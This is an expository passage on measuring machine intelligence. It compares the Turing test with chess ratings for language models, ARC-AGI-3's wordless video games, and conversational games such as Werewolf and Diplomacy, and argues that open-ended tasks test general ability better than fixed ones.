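Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in a Nature comment in early 2026 that current language models have human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the experiments with Jones.) They said general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either. They cited GPT-4.5's 73% and other results, such as gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

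Models' performance on tasks with checked answers deserves much more weight than their success in imitation games. A persona prompt, such as telling a model to be an introverted teenager, can double its win rate in an imitation game but won't help it prove a theorem. If Chen and his co-authors are right, it is mainly because of the models' performance on checked tasks, and their argument would lose little without the Turing test.

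Jones and Bergen draw a more cautious conclusion from the result that the comment cites. They suggest that the game tests humanlikeness, and that intelligence was once the main obstacle to seeming human but no longer is. In their view, no single test could settle whether a machine is intelligent, but talking with a live, suspicious person is a useful supplement to fixed lists of questions, which may have been in a model's training data. Temtsin and colleagues defend the test more strongly. They regard a pass as evidence of humanlike intelligence, say that no machine has passed under Turing's rules, and expect the test to stay central for years.

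Others want to abandon the Turing test. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark in its headline. "The next Turing tests", published in Science in August 2026, makes a more far-reaching criticism. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, the article argues that the test's focus on humanlike intelligence still shapes discussion of advanced AI, long after most researchers stopped using the test itself. The article also objects to judging a system by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

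That objection applies to the Nature comment as much as to the imitation game, because "human-level" is also a comparison with people. Conversation can be tested without that comparison. Laban and colleagues had a user ask a question with a known answer over several messages, so they could tell without a human witness that the model had lost track of what the user wanted.

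## The case for games as tests

An examiner doesn't have to rely on her impression of a conversation if she knows the right answer in advance, such as the price of hiring a hall. Games never require such a judgment, because the rules determine every result. Google returned to games in August 2025 partly for this reason. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its subsidiary Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, launched the Game Arena, where language models play one another in public.

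### Why Google went back to games

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues that fixed lists of questions become less useful as tests because models may have seen the answers in their training text, and the best models soon score close to 100%. Asking people to compare answers avoids both problems but makes the result depend on taste. Games have a clear result and get harder as the opponent improves.

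Charm doesn't help a chess player win, and memory alone doesn't get a player far. Carlsen and Nakamura reached a position not found in any recorded game after about ten moves each, so a chess match supplies new problems without anyone having to write them.

Testers can also keep raising the difficulty. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used a chess program called Dragon that has 25 skill levels. The lowest is rated about 250, a beginner's rating, and each level adds about 125 points, up to about 3,250. Chess is finite, so perfect play sets an upper limit, but nobody knows how far above today's programs that limit is.

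All this makes a chess result hard to fake, and stronger opponents can keep the test difficult. But they only demand more of the same skill, so the result still measures only chess. The argument for games is more interesting when the player is a language model, which can do other things as well, because its chess might reveal something that isn't apparent from its conversation.

### Elo ratings

Chess players' Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, use the same formula that Chatbot Arena applies to votes. In chess, the formula gives a player's expected score (*E*), counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

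Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rate Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and QUEEN, a chess-playing language model of their own, at 2697. QUEEN's expected score against Gemini is therefore

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(2201 - 2697)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-1.24}} \approx 0.946$$

QUEEN should score about 95 points in 100 games, for example by winning 95 and losing five, or by winning 90 and drawing ten.

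Researchers rate a newcomer by having it play opponents with known ratings, then finding the rating at which its expected scores add up to the points it won. For example, a model that takes 22½ points from 30 games against an engine (a chess-playing program) rated 1,000 has an average score of 0.75, which the formula gives for a rating of about 1,191. This method can't rate a model that loses every game, because a lower rating always fits its record better. The 514 that Bhaskar and colleagues list for a model that lost all 32 of its games is therefore only nominal.

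Even when a rating system works as intended, a rating based on 32 games is imprecise. If every game is between equally strong players, the most informative case, the margin of error is still about 120 points in each direction.

Ratings from different sources can also differ by far more than that. Bhaskar and colleagues rate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning effort set to high, at 2071. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, on the website chessbenchllm, rates the same model at the same setting at 1587. On a single scale, a player rated 2071 would be expected to score 94% against one rated 1587. The two sources used different opponents and instructions, and they tied their ratings to different scales on Lichess, a free chess site. Yet they nearly agree about Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 2201 and 2178. In the Game Arena, where models earn their ratings against one another, the same Gemini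 led in April 2026 with only 1415, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Although the result of a chess game needs no judge, a model's rating depends on choices such as which opponents and rating scale to use.

### How language models play chess

The Game Arena opened with a three-day knockout between eight models, which received the position as text and had no chess software to help them. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won every match and beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, where Grok repeatedly lost its queen. The Spectator's chess columnist called the standard of play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Kaggle then had every pair of models play more than 40 matches. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives the resulting ratings, estimated on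 a human scale, as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4.

Kolasani and colleagues first set an easier task, in which over 50 models played 30 games each against an opponent that chose its legal moves at random. On every turn, a model could view the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid command, or if it used ten exchanges without moving.

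Most models could not reliably beat this opponent. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, won 45.4% of their games on average. Other models won 0.7% of their games and lost 71.9% by breaking the instructions. GPT-4o, which usually passed as human in one imitation experiment, won one game, lost two and drew 27. Its games lasted about 97 moves on average, just short of the 100-move limit, so it usually avoided losing but couldn't beat an opponent that was giving its pieces away.

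Only o3 won all 30 games. With its reasoning effort set to low, o3 earned a rating of 758 against the Dragon engine, slightly above that of the average Chess.com member.

Some of these failures had little to do with chess. When Kolasani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the board and a list of legal moves, so that it only had to choose one, its score against the random player rose from 73% to 97%. *ChessArena* (2025) counts formatting errors separately from illegal moves. In one mode of play, o3 gave 51.1% of its answers in the wrong format but tried an illegal move in only 1.6%. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model with chess training, played illegal moves 0.2% of the time when it had a list of the legal ones and 30.7% when it didn't. Every language model in the *ChessArena* ranking finished below Maia-1100, an engine that imitates weak human players.

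Newer models rarely break the rules. These are ratings from chessbenchllm in November 2026, with the share of moves that were legal at the first attempt:

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** (medium effort) | Nov 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 99.8% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** (high effort) | Sept 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 99.5% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** (high effort) | Nov 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 98.2% |
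| **GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct** | Sept 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 99.6% |
| **GPT-5.4** (high effort) | Mar 2026 | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 99.7% |
| **Random mover** | | 400 | fixed | 100% |
| **GPT-4o** | Nov 2024 | −53 | −141 to 35 | 83.5% |

GPT-4o ranks below the random mover because the site allows one retry after an illegal move and then declares the game lost. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating rests on only 13 games, but even the bottom of its range is well above most amateurs. The rating is still far below a grandmaster's, and further below Stockfish's. chessbenchllm's operator expects the models to do worse against people, who are better than engines at finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly. Human players did this to OpenAI Five at Dota 2.

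### What good and bad chess reveal

GPT-4o's results show that a model can talk like a person and still be unable to keep track of one board through a game. The rule for how a bishop moves must have appeared many thousands of times in its training text. It had difficulty applying the rule to the particular pieces on the board, turn after turn, which ordinary conversation seldom requires. Laban and colleagues found a related weakness when they spread a question over several messages. Losing to a strong engine would mean little, since most people would lose too, but beating an opponent that moves at random takes almost no knowledge of openings or tactics.

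Chess performance also seems to correlate with other abilities better than success at imitation does. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between models' chess scores and their scores on a test of competitive programming. In the comparison by Zhang, Kreiman and colleagues, success at passing as human barely correlated with conventional measures.

Yet the table also shows that a chess rating can be a poor measure of general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no separate reasoning, is rated almost 500 points above GPT-5.4, a far more capable model from 2026. Something in how OpenAI trained the older model evidently suited it to chess. A model may therefore play well because it reasons well or because it has practised a lot, and its rating doesn't show which. Elon Musk wrote during the Game Arena tournament that xAI had "spent almost no effort on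 chess". If so, Grok's early wins were better evidence of general ability than the same wins by a model with chess training, but outsiders could not check his claim.

Specialised training can make language models strong at chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes one that learned from chess data and reached an estimated rating of 2630. Another, QUEEN, reached 2697 with only 4 billion parameters, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster on Lichess. It gets much of its strength from a chess engine's neural network, which Bhaskar and colleagues connected to a small general-purpose language model. Early in training, QUEEN was rated 1782, while a version without that network was rated 514.

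QUEEN can explain its moves, so its explanations can be tested as well as its play. GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations from QUEEN, Gemini and itself from 1 to 5 on how accurately they used chess ideas such as forks and pins. QUEEN scored 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.61. A model may well grade its own writing too generously, but Gemini also scored higher than QUEEN. On this evidence, QUEEN was the best player of the three but the worst at explaining why its moves were good, which a chess rating would not have shown.

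A general model that plays chess well without an engine is still more impressive than Deep Blue was. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat most club players, and it can also write a letter or plan a holiday. But the observer already knew about those other abilities from talking to it, so the evidence for them comes from conversation. Its chess adds evidence that it can plan and keep careful track of a position, though how much evidence depends on how much chess the developers included in its training.

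### Games that nobody has practised

If practice spoils chess as a test, a tester can choose a game the machine has never seen. General game playing was an early version of this idea. In 2005, researchers at Stanford University launched an annual competition in which each program received the rules of a game shortly before play and then had to play without human help. A program built only for chess could not have competed. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 by simulating many games from the current position and favouring the moves that tended to lead to wins.

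That method works for any game whose rules a program can simulate, so it is much broader than Deep Blue's. But changing the game may not change the test enough. The organisers wrote the rules in a formal language that the programs could run, so each program had an exact simulator, a list of legal moves and a definition of winning. The same three things made chess so easy to specialise in.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test made up of small original video games that come with no instructions. François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, set up the foundation with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The test's two predecessors consisted of still puzzles on coloured grids. In the new games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to find out what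 the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on what it has read, such as that keys open doors. They draw only on ideas that the designers consider basic to human thought, such as that objects persist, bounce and sometimes pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To rule out lucky wins, the designers ran players that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and required that these players beat no level after the introductory one.

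They also tried to define novelty. Suppose two games each take a 100-line program to solve. If a single program of 100 lines or fewer, half the combined length, can solve both, the games are probably too alike.

The score compares how many actions a player and people take when they first encounter a game. Every key press counts as an action, but thinking does not. This is the clearest answer yet to the objection that game-playing programs are narrow specialists. AlphaZero mastered chess by practising, which this scoring would penalise from the first move. The score is much closer than a chess rating to what Chollet wanted to measure.

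People can solve all of the games, most within a few minutes, but in March 2026 no leading AI system scored above 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, The Decoder reported, until Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

Weaker models still do poorly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first set of ARC puzzles and 81.7% on the second, but 2.55% on the games. A model that is good at static puzzles evidently can't always explore an unfamiliar world and work out what to do in it.

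A model's score on a game also depends on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Persona prompts have a similar effect in the imitation game, but they do more damage to the test's validity because they change how a machine comes across. Preserved reasoning helps the model learn the game by letting it remember what it has already tried, as people who take the test can.

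The value of the near-perfect scores as evidence depends on what the models had practised. The foundation believes that leading models saw many puzzles like those in its earlier tests, by accident or design. As evidence, its paper quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the ARC puzzles' code for matching colours to numbers although nobody had told it the code. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the working, millions of times over. The same could happen with games. The foundation keeps the games for official scoring private and recommends that private tests differ substantially from the public examples, but the grid and the style of play are now familiar.

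The results are still meaningful. A model that has practised on thousands of odd little games must still work out the next one, and doing so in about as few moves as a person is a broad skill by the standards of chess programs. Its breadth is limited, though, since Claude Fable 5.2 does almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but falls short on more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes using a wider sample of games, drawn from all those that people have designed or will design for other people to play, instead of commissioning games for a test. It calls this set the "Multiverse of Human Games". A machine would get the same playing time as a typical human player, and the tester would compare how well each had learned. The paper describes its own collection as a very small first step.

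Testing a machine on a fair sample of existing games stops the tester from favouring what the machine happens to be good at. But well-known games have guides, videos and years of discussion online, so the machine may have already read how to play them well. People also design games to be enjoyable and learnable for people, so part of French's objection about the seagulls still applies. An intelligent machine with very different senses might learn these games slowly, though its score would depend on how well it played, not on whether it played like a human.

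### Games played by talking

Chess and the ARC games leave out other people's intentions, which are a large part of conversation. The Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026 to test models when they lack information and opponents may deceive them. A poker player has to guess an opponent's cards from the opponent's bets, and can win with a poor hand by betting as if it were good.

Werewolf is played entirely through conversation. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest are villagers who have to work out who the werewolves are. The players discuss whom they suspect and vote to remove somebody, while the werewolves lie to turn suspicion on others. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf. The models could notice, for example, that a player's votes contradicted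 what the player had said. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes both models, but Google has published the code for the games so that others can check how the games work.

Players can win Werewolf through charm, and a werewolf who persuades the village to remove an innocent player has played well. Votes won by flattery distort the ratings on Chatbot Arena, but influencing voters is the skill that Werewolf tests, and the rules still determine which team has won.

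However, the result is less informative than it looks. Werewolf is a team game, so a poor player can win because its teammates are good, and a fair ranking needs many games with different teams. The Game Arena also pits models against other models, and one that has learned to mislead Gemini might not mislead a suspicious person.

Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players can break their promises, but few attacks succeed without an ally. In 2022, Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that Cicero had played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Nothing its opponents wrote during play indicated that they thought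 it was a machine, although nobody had asked them to look for one.

That seems to combine the strengths of both tests, a free conversation and a definite winner, but a win did not show which part of Cicero was responsible. A planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a separate language model wrote messages to suit the plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games to find out, and concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) that Cicero relied on its strategy and was weak at deception and persuasion. Cicero had therefore won mainly through an ability like the one chess tests, although people value the game for its talk.

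Werewolf tests conversation more directly than Diplomacy because it has no board on which a player could get ahead without talking. But the conversation in both games is narrow. Players can discuss alliances or suspicions for hours without needing to know what a sonnet is. Cicero's language model had learned from the messages in about 40,000 earlier games of Diplomacy, and it would have conversed poorly on any other subject.

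### Fixed tasks and open ones

These cases don't support a sharp distinction between games and conversation. Weintraub's program won the Loebner Prize by talking, but it had to master only one style of conversation, and Weintraub knew which one. The Winograd schema challenge used ordinary English, but developers trained for it as they would for a board game. In both, as in chess, the designers knew what the machine would have to do and could prepare it for that alone.

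An unseen ARC game is more like a determined interrogator than like chess. The machine's designers can't predict what either will require, so they have to give the machine some general way of coping. A test's strength therefore seems to depend more on whether the task is fixed in advance or open than on whether the machine plays or talks.

Openness comes in degrees, and a test can be open in one respect and fixed in another. ARC-AGI-3 leaves the rules and the goal open but fixes the screen and the controls, while a conversation can turn to any subject at any moment. Interrogators who stick to small talk make a conversation test much less open than its rules allow. A test also becomes less open as developers learn what to expect from it, which may already have happened with the ARC games.

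An interrogator who wants an open test with a definite result can invent a game. She might explain over several messages how two players bid for numbered cards, change one rule halfway through, and ask the machine to play. The machine has to understand her explanation and remember the change, and she can tell from the rules whether it won.
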